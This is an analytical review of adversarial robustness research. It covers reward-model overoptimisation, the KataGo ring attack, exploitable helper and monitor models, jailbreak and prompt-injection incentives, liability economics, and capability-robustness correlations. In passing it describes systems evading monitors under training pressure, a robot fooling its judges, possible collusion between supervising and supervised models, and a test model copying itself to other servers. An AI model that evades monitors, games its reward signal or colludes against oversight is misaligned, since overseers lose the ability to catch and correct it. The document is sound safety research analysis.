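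More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, modelled the true quality of answers as draws from a bell curve and proved that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* the limit on divergence. Developers should therefore raise *K* only in step with log *M*, which means that doubling the safe amount of optimisation requires squaring the number of comparisons. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the predicted dependence on *M* fitted the best gold scores closely. In the most favourable version of the theory, those 500 times as many comparisons raise the ceiling on the gain by only about 37%.

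These results are about average quality, and a divergence limit that protects the average may do little about a rare disaster. If the original model gives a certain disastrous answer with probability *p*, a limit of *K* lets training raise that probability to any *q* that satisfies

$$q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p} \;\le\; K$$

Picking the best of 8,192 answers uses a divergence of about 8 by the standard formula. Within a divergence of 8, the probability of an answer can rise from one in a billion to as high as 42%. Picking the best of 8,192 multiplies that probability by at most 8,192, which raises it only to about eight in a million. Reinforcement learning has no such cap on the multiplier, so if a reward model badly overrates one very rare answer, training could make that answer common within the same divergence limit.

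Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) proved a more general result of this kind in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Under the conditions they describe, simple or random behaviour is safe, but a sufficiently capable system that pursues a fixed, slightly wrong objective tends to cause a catastrophe. Limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something valuable.

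The same problem affects monitors, which are models that watch another system for bad behaviour. If developers train a system to set off fewer alarms, it can do so by behaving better or by misbehaving in ways the monitor misses, and the training signal doesn't distinguish the two. Keeping the monitor out of training reduces the pressure to evade it, but may not eliminate that pressure. FAR.AI points out in its essay that a laboratory will be reluctant to throw away an expensive model that fails one check, and will probably adjust the training and try again. Suppose a check wrongly passes a dangerous model 5% of the time. If the laboratory tests 20 dangerous versions and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

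### The Go experiments

The clearest example of how much searching for failures can raise their frequency comes from Go, a board game in which players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They expected KataGo to be unusually hard to exploit because it plays far better than any human and learned by playing against itself, so it had always trained against an opponent that was trying to win.

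The researchers trained an attacking program against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights, and in a game it could only make legal moves. It started by playing randomly against early, weak versions of KataGo, then faced stronger ones as it began to win.

Training the first attacker took only 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without looking ahead, by luring it into passing when the scoring rules favoured the attacker. After the researchers stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

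A second search, against the patched program, found a deeper flaw. The new attacker induces KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. Training this attacker took 14% as much computing as training KataGo. At 4,096 "visits", a measure of how much it searches ahead before each move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but the attacker still won 97.3% of 1,000 games. At ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, the attacker won 72% of 50 games.

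Yet most amateurs can beat the attacker. Its training rewarded it only for beating KataGo, so it never learned to play Go well. Nearly all its moves set up one mistake that KataGo makes and people don't. An amateur who sees the ring in danger defends it, and the attacker has no other strengths. As in rock-paper-scissors, KataGo beats professionals, the attacker beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the attacker. An overall measure of playing strength would rank the attacker far below KataGo and would not predict the result when the two play.

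In *Go has been un-solved*, an online discussion of the attack, KataGo's creator David Wu estimated that large rings of the vulnerable kind arise naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years and usually makes the Go news. Wu suspects that KataGo's network miscounts a ring's liberties, the adjacent empty points that a group of stones needs to avoid capture. The network passes information between neighbouring points one step at a time, and it may count liberties by adding them up along the group. In a ring, the count can keep going round and include the same liberties more than once. This shortcut would work in more than 99.9% of games, so ordinary training did little to correct it, but the attacker created these rings in nearly every game.

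Finding the attack took a lot of computing, 14% of the amount used to train KataGo, but people could then use it without a computer's help. A Go expert on the research team learned the strategy by studying the attacking program's games, then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert won even after giving the bot nine free stones, an advantage that would almost certainly let a human professional beat any opponent. The attacking program also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that it had never trained against.

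### Defending a Go program

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original attacker had lost all 50 test games against a version that used only 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the improved program, the attacker used a slightly different ring and won 47% of games when the program used 4,096 visits.

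In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two alternatives. One alternative was nine rounds of training, in each of which an attacker learned to beat the current defender and the defender then trained against that attacker. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which passes information between neighbouring points, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The table gives the win rates of attackers trained against each defence, including a result from FAR.AI's summary, *Beyond the Board*.

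| Defence | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (May 2023) | 4,096 | 47% |
| Training on ring positions (December 2023) | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions (December 2023) | 65,536 | 27% |
| Training on ring positions (May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

After the nine rounds, the defender lost only a few per cent of its games to the attackers it had trained against. Most of the new attackers used further variations on the ring, which look much the same to people. One instead exploited a rule against repeating positions to get KataGo to give away two stones for nothing, and won 91% of games at 512 visits.

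The vision transformer's failure counts against the part of Wu's explanation that attributes the weakness to convolutional networks, but not against the other part, that rings are too rare in self-play for a program to learn about them. In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, Wu added that ring positions come in an enormous number of varieties, which differ in size, liberties and what lies inside the ring. An attacker finds one or two that work and has no reason to look for others, so a defender trained against it learns about only those.

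The defences did make attacks harder, and Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. A faster way to generate varied attacks might therefore make this kind of training work much better. The defenders also didn't learn during the attack, and a program that kept learning from its defeats would be harder to beat. In the April 2025 version of their paper, Tseng and colleagues still conclude that none of the three defences withstands an attacker that adapts to it.

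### When one model supervises another

The FAR.AI essay applies these findings to AI safety. Most plans for aligning a powerful main system rely on helper models to train or check it, such as reward models or models that examine another model for hidden goals. The essay argues that helpers will probably be exploitable and that many of these plans will therefore fail. It rates the risk as high when the main system trains on the helper's scores, because training then rewards exploiting the helper. It rates the risk as lower for a system that only imitates human examples, or for a tool that inspects a finished model. Cutting the main system off from the internet keeps human attackers out but doesn't remove this risk, because the helper still has to interact with the system it supervises.

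The essay gave subjective estimates of a 20% chance that adversarial robustness will be solved before AI transforms the world, a 45% chance that it will be solved only afterwards, and a 35% chance that it will never be solved. "Solved" here means that nobody can in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, though smaller failures may remain.

However, the searcher may be weak. The essay itself calls gradient descent "relatively stupid", and developers can limit how far it moves a model. The Go results make this less reassuring, since an attacker that most amateurs can beat still defeated its target. But that attacker could query its target freely over millions of moves. A system that faces an unfamiliar check once, at the end of training, has a much harder task.

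Another reply is that people can keep correcting the reward model. It only has to be right about the answers that the main system currently gives, not about every possible answer. If training starts to exploit an error, the bad answers will appear in the data that people review, and the next version of the reward model will score them properly. On this view, a lack of robustness mainly means that training needs more human feedback to reach the same result. This is the low-stakes argument again, and it holds only if people recognise the bad answers before one of them causes serious harm. In an example from the essay, a robot fooled the people judging it by learning to look as if it were grasping an object when it wasn't.

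A much more capable helper might be impossible to fool. KataGo's errors involve a concept that human beginners learn easily, and a model with broader understanding might not have such gaps. The essay takes this possibility seriously, but it also points out that people are general reasoners and cults still manipulate some of them. KataGo was already far stronger than its attacker, so a large advantage in skill at the task is not enough by itself to prevent exploitation. Whether broader capability brings robustness is an empirical question, and evidence from language models bears on it more directly than evidence from Go.

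The last objection, which the 2022 post by Hendrycks and others lists without endorsing, is that two intelligent systems able to reason about each other will necessarily collude. A helper that can't be fooled would then be useless, because it would choose to approve the main system's bad behavior. "Necessarily" seems too strong, since two systems with different goals may have little to gain from cooperating, and an ordinary reward model has no goals to bargain over. But the objection shows that robustness can't guarantee honest supervision once the helpers are capable agents.

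In its essay, FAR.AI describes adversarial robustness as a crowded field with modest progress. It prefers work on "fault-tolerant" alignment, meaning methods that still succeed when the helpers are exploitable. So one can accept that searching makes rare failures common and still prefer weakening the search, or limiting what it can achieve, to trying to remove the failures.

### Why a fixed test can't bound the worst case

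Defences for language models that looked nearly perfect on fixed sets of attacks have mostly failed against attackers who adapted to them. The Go defenders followed the same pattern, and simple logic explains it. If *T* is the set of inputs in a test and *S* the larger set that an attacker can choose from, then

$$\max_{x\in T}\;\mathbb{E}_{o\sim M(x)}[L(x,o)] \;\le\; \max_{x\in S}\;\mathbb{E}_{o\sim M(x)}[L(x,o)]$$

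A test can therefore show that the worst case is at least as bad as the worst result the testers saw, but it can't rule out a worse one. Adding more fixed questions doesn't change this unless the questions cover all of *S* or there is a proof about the inputs they leave out.

If a defence withstands a long run of randomly drawn attacks, the result puts a statistical upper bound on its failure rate only for attacks drawn in the same way. An attacker who sees the defence first will avoid the kinds of attack it blocks, so the better it does on published attacks, the less they resemble the ones it will face next.

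Language models make the problem worse because *S* has no clear boundary. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, contrast them with image classifiers, for which researchers could at least agree on a limit to how much an attacker may change each pixel. Almost any text might lead a language model to produce something harmful, and "harmful" has no formal definition. Researchers often use another language model to judge the answers, but an attack that fools the target may also fool the judge, which then records a successful attack as a failure. A defence that used the same judge to filter answers would get a perfect score however many harmful answers it let through.

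An adaptive test, in which the testers know the defence and try to beat it, can measure how much effort it takes to find a failure, though it can't prove that none exists. That effort can be measured in computing power or in the hours experts need to defeat a system's safeguards. By this measure, the nine rounds of training gave KataGo partial protection. A fresh attacker trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096.

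## Which kinds of reliability companies have reason to pay for

Making a system harder to break takes staff time and computing power, and it can make the system worse at its ordinary work. A company will do this anyway if it expects customers, courts or regulators to reward the result. The second premise of the argument for worst-case research is that customers reward average-case reliability, so safety researchers can leave it to industry. Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, went further in 2020, arguing that research on one common kind of robustness does little to prevent catastrophe even when it succeeds, because companies use the progress to release products sooner.

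### A score of one out of ten

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), Critch rated ten areas of AI research by how much new work in each would help prevent risks on the scale of human extinction. Out-of-distribution robustness, a system's ability to cope with inputs unlike its training data, tied for the lowest score, 1 out of 10. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, got 8. He also scored how neglected each area was, giving out-of-distribution robustness 5 out of 10 for 2015, 3 for 2020 and a forecast of 1 for 2030. Critch called all these scores "entirely subjective".

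In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), Critch thought robustness to changing conditions would never be neglected, because nobody can sell a product that breaks whenever the world changes. He gave the example of a car trained on dry roads, which should either pull over or learn to drive in the wet when it rains. He saw no chance that Uber, Google or Amazon would release products without thinking about such problems.

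He scored the area low on helpfulness partly because he thought progress in it would mostly help companies deploy more AI more quickly. His other reason was that its researchers seldom think hard about society, so they tend to miss the consequences of what they help to build. He still gave the area 4 out of 10 for educational value and encouraged people who worry about extinction to learn from it.

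Critch's low score for out-of-distribution robustness has only a limited bearing on worst-case research. The reliability he expected companies to pay for is largely average-case reliability under a new distribution, such as a car driving well on most wet days. His table has no entry for adversarial robustness. Elsewhere in the same post, he gave a reason to want far more reliability than any one customer would notice. If an AI operation happens a million times and a single disaster is unacceptable, even a 55% chance of avoiding one requires each operation to be safe with a probability of about 99.99994%. An operation may be safe in its first thousand trials, under controlled conditions, but Critch himself says that whether it will stay safe for a million more in a changing world is a question about out-of-distribution robustness. Paul Christiano pointed out in the comments that answering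 such questions is basically the goal of that field.

### Two models of the decision to release

Christiano also questioned the claim about faster release. Critch seemed to assume that a company releases a system once its reliability reaches some fixed level. On that assumption, research that improves reliability makes the release earlier without making the released system more reliable. Critch confirmed this was more or less his view. Christiano thought it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities together, releasing a system when, say, its reliability and speed add up to a certain total.

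Suppose a company's agent scores 70 for reliability and 40 for speed today, and both scores rise by 5 points a year. In Critch's model, the company releases the agent when reliability reaches 90. In Christiano's, it releases the agent when the two scores add up to 150. Without any outside change, both models have the company releasing the agent in four years. Now suppose that researchers publish a method that immediately adds 10 points of reliability.

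| | Years until release | Reliability at release | Speed at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new method, either model | 4 | 90 | 60 |
| New method, Critch's model | 2 | 90 | 50 |
| New method, Christiano's model | 3 | 95 | 55 |

In Critch's model, the public gets the agent two years earlier, but it is no more reliable. In Christiano's model, the public gets half of the improvement in reliability, and the rest is traded for an earlier release.

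Both are special cases of one rule. Let the company release when reliability plus *w* times speed reaches a fixed total, where *w* is the weight it gives to speed. If reliability rises by *a* points a year and speed by *b*, a method that adds *g* points of reliability raises the reliability of the released system by

$$g\cdot\frac{wb}{a+wb}$$

and brings the release forward by *g*/(*a* + *wb*) years. Critch's model sets *w* to 0 and Christiano's example sets it to 1. At *w* = 0.1, only 0.9 of the 10 points survive. Critch replied that reliability is "a strongly dominant factor", so that treating it as the only one is roughly correct. In these terms he was claiming that *w* is small, and neither he nor Christiano offered a measurement.

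The weight companies give to reliability probably varies by use. They sold chatbots that regularly made things up, which suggests they did not hold them to a high fixed threshold. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) suggests that unreliability has slowed the adoption of language models in the core business of banks and in other high-stakes settings, which looks much more like a threshold. Critch's model may therefore best describe the riskiest uses, which matter most here.

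### Failures that buyers can't see

Suppose the agent also fails dangerously once in a million requests, and a new method reduces this to once in a billion. If customers can't detect the difference, neither the reliability score nor the speed score changes. In both models, the company still releases the agent after four years rather than sooner, and each request is a thousand times less likely to fail dangerously. Critch's objection to robustness research therefore fails for reliability that buyers don't notice.

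A company has little reason to adopt an improvement that its customers don't notice. If the method reduces speed by 2 points, Christiano's total of 150 arrives about ten weeks later, and a company that uses it loses ten weeks of sales for a benefit that nobody will pay for. Trade-offs like this are common in engineering. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that even a simple linear controller for an industrial plant performs worse on average when engineers design it to withstand the worst disturbances. Similarly, training a language model to be more harmless can make it less helpful.

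A worst-case method therefore has to be nearly free, or someone has to make companies pay for it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, accepts that safer designs can reduce performance and recommends measuring the loss under conditions as close as possible to real use. It aims to "expand the Pareto frontier", which means finding designs that offer more safety for the same performance. Its example is models that write out their reasoning before answering, which gives overseers something to read and also improves the answers, so companies would have adopted the design even if nobody had cared about safety.

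If buyers can see dangerous failures, a bank might refuse to let an agent move money until testers show that fewer than one in a million hijacking attempts succeed. A method that achieves this rate lets the bank deploy the agent sooner, with the failure rate at the bank's limit, as in Critch's model. The bank's total risk may increase, because an agent that can move money does more damage when it fails than one that can only answer questions.

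People take more risks when an activity becomes safer, which economists call risk compensation. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents a model, by Robert Trager and four colleagues, in which competing companies choose how much safety to give up for performance. After a safety breakthrough, a company could keep its performance the same and be safer. It could also build a riskier, more capable system to beat its rivals, and in the model this competition can cancel the whole safety benefit. But a company already at the highest performance it can practically reach can't trade extra safety for more performance, so any safety improvement reduces the risk. Safety research may therefore help most when companies care least about safety, although such companies will adopt only methods that don't reduce performance. The model also leaves out the possibility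 that safety research raises the highest attainable performance, which would remove some of the benefit even for these companies.

### Harm to outsiders

Buyers can care a great deal about rare failures, as passengers do about plane crashes. Who gets hurt also matters, and Trout sorts accidents by both victim and size. The AI examples here are his.

| | Customers are the victims | Outsiders are the victims |
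|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A user follows a chatbot's bad advice | A model reproduces somebody's copyrighted text |
| Large and rare | A coding agent adds a bug that shuts down a major platform | A model under test copies itself to other servers and commits serious cybercrimes |

Customers can punish a seller for accidents in the middle column if they can tell which products are safe. A company that stopped its models from making things up would win business from its rivals, and Trout expects companies to spend heavily on trying. He expects them to spend much less on preventing rare catastrophes that hurt outsiders, because doing so brings no reliable competitive advantage. The false tip that Claude submitted in Philadelphia was a small accident of this kind, because the police weren't customers and couldn't switch to a competitor.

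The second premise should therefore say that the market supplies the reliability that customers can see and that protects them. This is usually average-case reliability, but a frequent failure that hurts only outsiders can persist for years, as when a factory steadily leaks a little poison into a river.

Externalities, or harms to outsiders, are central to Critch's account of extinction. Someone who drives to work, for example, gets the whole benefit of the trip but bears only a tiny part of the pollution. Critch expected AI companies to face strong pressure over the kinds of safety that are obviously their job. He worried more about harms that arise between companies, industries or countries and that nobody in particular is responsible for preventing. If he is right, the main danger would remain even if every company sold a highly robust model.

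### Losses larger than a company can pay

Courts can make a company pay for harm to outsiders, but they can't collect more than the company has. Suppose a company with $20 billion runs a 0.1% risk each year of an accident as costly as Hurricane Katrina, which did about $125 billion of damage according to *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025). The expected damage is $125 million a year, but the company's own expected loss is only $20 million. On financial grounds, it should refuse to spend $30 million a year to remove the risk, even though the public would gain far more than that.

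Friedman says the Covid-19 pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. For a disaster on that scale, the expected damage is $16 billion a year, but the company's expected loss is still $20 million. Once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt the company, its owners save nothing by making it smaller. A limit on what courts can collect weakens the incentive most for the most extreme disasters, where worst-case research is supposed to help.

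Trout doubts that inability to pay is the main problem. He tested which AI companies could survive a bill of $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could. Several startups could not in 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic might have managed it by raising more money, and both have grown much larger since. He also suspects that Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

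The two authors disagree less than they seem to, because they have different disasters in mind. A large technology company can pay for a $20 billion accident but not a $16 trillion one. Trout's broader point, that other pressures matter more, is persuasive for accidents of the smaller size. A startup that loses money every year may fear falling behind its rivals more than a lawsuit over an accident that will probably never happen. In 2024 OpenAI spent an estimated $5 billion or more on research and development, about one and a half times its revenue. Any company in such a race falls behind when it moves computing power from capability to safety.

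Rivals can also copy safety research. Friedman notes that a company that develops a tool for controlling AI can't easily stop others from using it, so it pays the full cost and gets only part of the benefit. This is a reason for charities and governments to fund worst-case research even if companies would use the results.

### Commercial and legal reasons to invest

Companies have reason to pay for some kinds of worst-case reliability. AI agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email and the agent follows them. If an agent sends a customer's passwords to an attacker, the customer knows which product failed. Companies that want to sell agents therefore have a strong reason to make them resist inputs chosen by an attacker, and the premise that the market ignores adversarial robustness is too broad to cover this case.

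Companies have also put money into making models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with requests its developers trained it to refuse. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, reports real progress and attributes it more to "effort and investment" than to models getting smarter. This is evidence that companies will pay for at least some protection against people who search for failures. However, they guard against some kinds of misuse much more heavily than others, and the speaker's team had still broken every model it tested.

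Reputation gives companies a similar incentive. However, an AI accident as notorious as the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant would damage the whole industry, so careful companies would also suffer for others' mistakes. Trout argues that this shared reputation tempts each company to rely on the others' precautions.

Lawyers disagree about how much liability can do. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that liability deals directly with the core policy problem, responding to three authors who saw lawsuits mainly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. LawAI, a legal research institute, warns that courts couldn't make anyone pay for a harm too large to insure, and that strict rules in one country may send developers to another. Friedman proposes that when a company can't pay for a catastrophe, the other leading AI companies should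 cover the rest, with riskier companies paying more, which would give them a financial reason to watch each other. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, favours compulsory insurance against catastrophes, arguing that an insurer cares about losses and not about which client wins the AI race.

Legislators have begun to impose duties of their own. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is trivial for companies of this size. The act is more likely to work through disclosure, since a company that has published its safety commitments can't break them quietly. But it doesn't require models to reach any particular level of reliability.

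Pressure from outsiders also tends to make companies work on the kinds of reliability that outsiders can check. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* points out that a company under pressure from regulators or the public will try to satisfy them, which may differ from reducing the risk. In jailbreak testing, the company often controls what outsiders learn. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe researchers who report a jailbreak and then face confidentiality agreements and a private assessment by a company with an incentive to play down the finding.

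*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models how a regulator interacts with the creator of a general-purpose AI system and the specialists who adapt it for particular uses. In this model, weak safety requirements that fall mainly on the specialists can reduce safety, whereas rules for both the creator and the specialists avoid the problem.

The evidence that companies still spend too little is suggestive but indirect. Trout cites press reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them after release, and that OpenAI disbanded its team for controlling future superhuman systems. He also cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have more priority. When the question listed biased decisions among its examples of safety problems, fewer people answered "much more", and Trout infers that catastrophic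 risks are especially neglected. The change of wording is weak evidence for that inference, and none of these facts measures what companies spend on worst-case reliability.

Companies could also spend more on reliability as they grow. Redwood Research argues that if each gain in capability is worth less to a developer than the last, a more capable developer will give up more of its progress for safety, but that this effect is weaker in practice because advances spread to rivals.

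### How much of safety research should go to robustness

Even supporters of adversarial robustness have asked for only a modest share of safety researchers' time. In an online exchange about misuse, one supporter suggested at most 5% or 10%, and expected about 10,000 people to be working on AI safety by the end of the decade. That would mean 500 to 1,000 people working on robustness. The supporter worried that the most popular areas of safety research could not absorb so many newcomers. In an organisation with a dozen researchers, the same share is about one person, who might well do more good working on something else.

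A sceptic in the same exchange replied that companies can limit serious misuse without highly robust models, by checking who their customers are and watching what they do. The sceptic added that companies have their own reasons to prevent serious misuse, because a serious case would be a huge threat to their business. This is Critch's argument about neglect, applied to hostile users instead of changing roads. Like the case for retraining, it is weaker for a single disaster that arrives without warning than for damage that becomes visible early.

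Other critics object more to the kind of work than to the amount. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, FAR.AI preferred fault-tolerant alignment partly because so few people were working on it. ICLR Blogposts' *Do not write jailbreak papers* urges researchers to avoid producing new jailbreaks unless the work is likely to reveal a previously unknown vulnerability. Another successful attack on a model already known to be breakable gives a company little reason to change its plans. A defence that barely reduces performance could be in use within months, even at companies that would never have paid to develop it.

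How much effort robustness deserves also depends on where the harm will come from. Christiano told Critch that, in many people's view, much of the expected harm from AI comes from behaviour that testers would have recognised as bad if they had seen it during training. If so, the hard part is making good behaviour hold up outside training, and robustness deserves a good deal of effort. Critch expected most of the danger to come from interactions that no single developer controls. On his view, someone who has learned the lessons of robustness research should probably work on accountability instead.

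## Whether robustness improves as models become more capable

If more capable models were automatically harder to break, safety researchers could leave robustness to the companies developing them. The case for worst-case research assumes that greater capability does not automatically bring robustness. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, list arguments on both sides. One is that a system fooled by a slightly altered picture would not count as superintelligent. On the other side, optical illusions fool intelligent people, and attackers get stronger along with the systems they attack. Ren and colleagues distrust such verbal arguments, so they measured how closely scores on safety tests follow general capability. Hendrycks, who had the idea for the study, had already argued in 2022 that general progress barely helps adversarial robustness.

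### From twelve benchmarks to one score

The researchers began with a table that had one row for each language model and one column for each of twelve ordinary benchmarks, on subjects such as school mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that benchmarks with more widely spread scores would not count for more. The rescaled table is called *B* here.

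They then looked for the weights *w*, one for each benchmark, that spread the models out as far as possible when each row becomes a single number:

$$w=\arg\max_{\|w\|=1}\operatorname{Var}(Bw), \qquad s=Bw$$

*w* is the first principal component, and each model's entry in *s* is its capability score. One number can stand in for twelve because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others. In the study's main sample of 26 chat models, trained to follow instructions and hold a conversation, the score accounts for about 71% of the variation in benchmark results. Mixtral 8x22B had the highest score, 4.85, and Qwen-1.5 0.5B, a very small model, had the lowest, −7.56.

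Finally, the researchers ranked the models by capability, ranked them again by each safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation. When there are no ties, this is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

where *dᵢ* is the difference between model *i*'s two ranks and *m* is the number of models. The correlation is 100% if the rankings agree completely and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. Four models that rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on capability and 2, 1, 4, 3 on safety would give 60%. The result is the safety benchmark's capabilities correlation. For comparison, ordinary benchmarks have an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low.

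For image classifiers, accuracy on ImageNet served as the capability score.

### Hard examples and deliberate attacks

In every row of the table, a higher score on the benchmark means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What the model faces | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that classifiers find hard | 97.9% |
| ANLI | Reasoning questions chosen because they fooled earlier language models | 81.5% |
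| AdvGLUE | Standard language questions with typos, paraphrases and other changes | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Similar questions with stronger, optimised changes of wording | 45.8% |
| GCG | Harmful requests followed by a string of text that an algorithm found using a model's gradients | −28.4% |
| Human jailbreaks | Harmful requests inside templates that people wrote | −31.4% |
| PGD | Photographs with small pixel changes that an algorithm chose to cause a mistake | −41.8% |
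| TAP | Harmful requests that another language model reworded to get past refusals | −42.8% |

GCG stands for greedy coordinate gradient, PGD for projected gradient descent and TAP for tree of attacks with pruning.

Performance on naturally hard examples follows capability very closely. ImageNet-A ranks classifiers in almost the same order as ImageNet does, so anyone who builds a better classifier will raise its ImageNet-A score without trying to. Ren and colleagues suggest that ImageNet-A and ANLI may have measured something distinct in the models of their day but have since become ordinary tests of ability. Against the attacks in the lower half of the table, more capable models did no better and, if anything, slightly worse. The argument for worst-case research predicts this difference. Safety researchers who work on ANLI are duplicating what companies will do anyway, which is probably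 not true of those who work on jailbreaks.

A test of rule-following gave a similar result. The correlation with model capability was 41.6% when the test checked whether models obeyed a set of rules, but 16.1% when a simulated user tried to trick them into breaking the rules.

The distinction between natural and optimised inputs doesn't fully explain the split, however. The AdvGLUE attacks were also optimised, though against an older generation of models, while people wrote the human jailbreaks by hand. The original GLUE questions, without any attack, already have a 61.7% correlation with general ability, so the alterations barely reduced the correlation. AdvGLUE also measures right answers, whereas the jailbreak sets measure refusals. More capable models give more right answers, but knowing more doesn't by itself make a model refuse.

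### What the negative correlations measure

A jailbreak test counts every failed attack in the model's favour, even when the attack fails because the model is too weak to do what the attacker wants. For example, a very small model may agree to write a phishing email and then produce nonsense. The study's figures for 27 base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to converse or refuse, suggest that this matters a lot.

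| Test set | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests with no attack | −65.5% | −18.2% |
| GCG | −61.5% | −28.4% |
| Human jailbreaks | −79.2% | −31.4% |
| TAP | −78.7% | −42.8% |

Base models have little or no refusal training for an attack to overcome, yet their correlations are much more negative than those of chat models, even for plain requests. The most likely explanation is that more capable base models are better at writing harmful text. If chat models have a weaker version of this effect, it could be hiding some robustness that they gain from capability.

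In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) counted only the harmful requests that a model had refused before the attack, so that requests it already complied with did not count as successful attacks. On that measure, among Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the larger ones were consistently more robust to the GCG attack. The researchers attribute this to safety training, which they think larger models learn from more efficiently.

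The sample in *Safetywashing* is also small. With 26 models, chance alone produces a correlation beyond ±39% about one time in twenty, and only one of the three jailbreak sets, TAP, has a correlation outside that range. The models aren't independent either, since eight of them are Qwen-1.5 in different sizes. The results are good evidence against a strong positive relationship between capability and jailbreak scores, but weak evidence that capability makes models easier to break. None of the 26 was a leading closed model, and GPT-4o ranked clearly above all of them when Ren and colleagues added it to the capability ranking.

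The three jailbreak sets consist of transferred attacks, which the attackers did not adapt to each model under test. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much this can understate the danger. GCG strings optimised on a model with 0.5 billion parameters succeeded 15% of the time on Qwen3-8B, while the same kind of attack run directly on Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 73% of the time. The comparison is rough because the two targets are different models. But a model can do well against transferred attacks merely because it differs from the one they were developed on, and a fixed set of attacks can't bound the worst case anyway.

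The PGD result has a different weakness, because Ren and colleagues used mainly adversarially trained classifiers for it, whereas they used ordinary ones for ImageNet-A. Of the 64 classifiers on their PGD list, 52 are versions of four networks from the ResNet family, nearly all trained against attacks of various strengths. Stronger training makes such a network better at resisting PGD but usually worse on ordinary photographs. The −41.8% may therefore mostly reflect this tradeoff and be weak evidence of what happens when a classifier becomes more capable in other ways.

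A correlation also can't show causation. If the richest companies built the most capable models and also paid for the best safeguards, capability and robustness would rise together even if capability gave no protection. Ren and colleagues warn that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good. A benchmark that scored models by coin toss would also have a correlation near zero. They recommend measuring correlations again as training methods change. If a widely used method made robustness rise with capability, safety researchers could work on other problems.

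### Results from newer models

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found a weak relationship between capability and robustness. It compared scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with resistance to attacks that people devised in a public competition to break AI agents. The R² was 0.097, which means that a straight line through the data explains less than 10% of the differences in robustness. GPQA is a reasonable stand-in for capability because it had a capabilities correlation of 77.7% in *Safetywashing*.

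This result deals with some of the objections to the earlier study, because the models are newer and the attacks came from people competing to break them. But it is still a correlation across models from different companies, and the attacks were again a selected set that AISI applied to many models.

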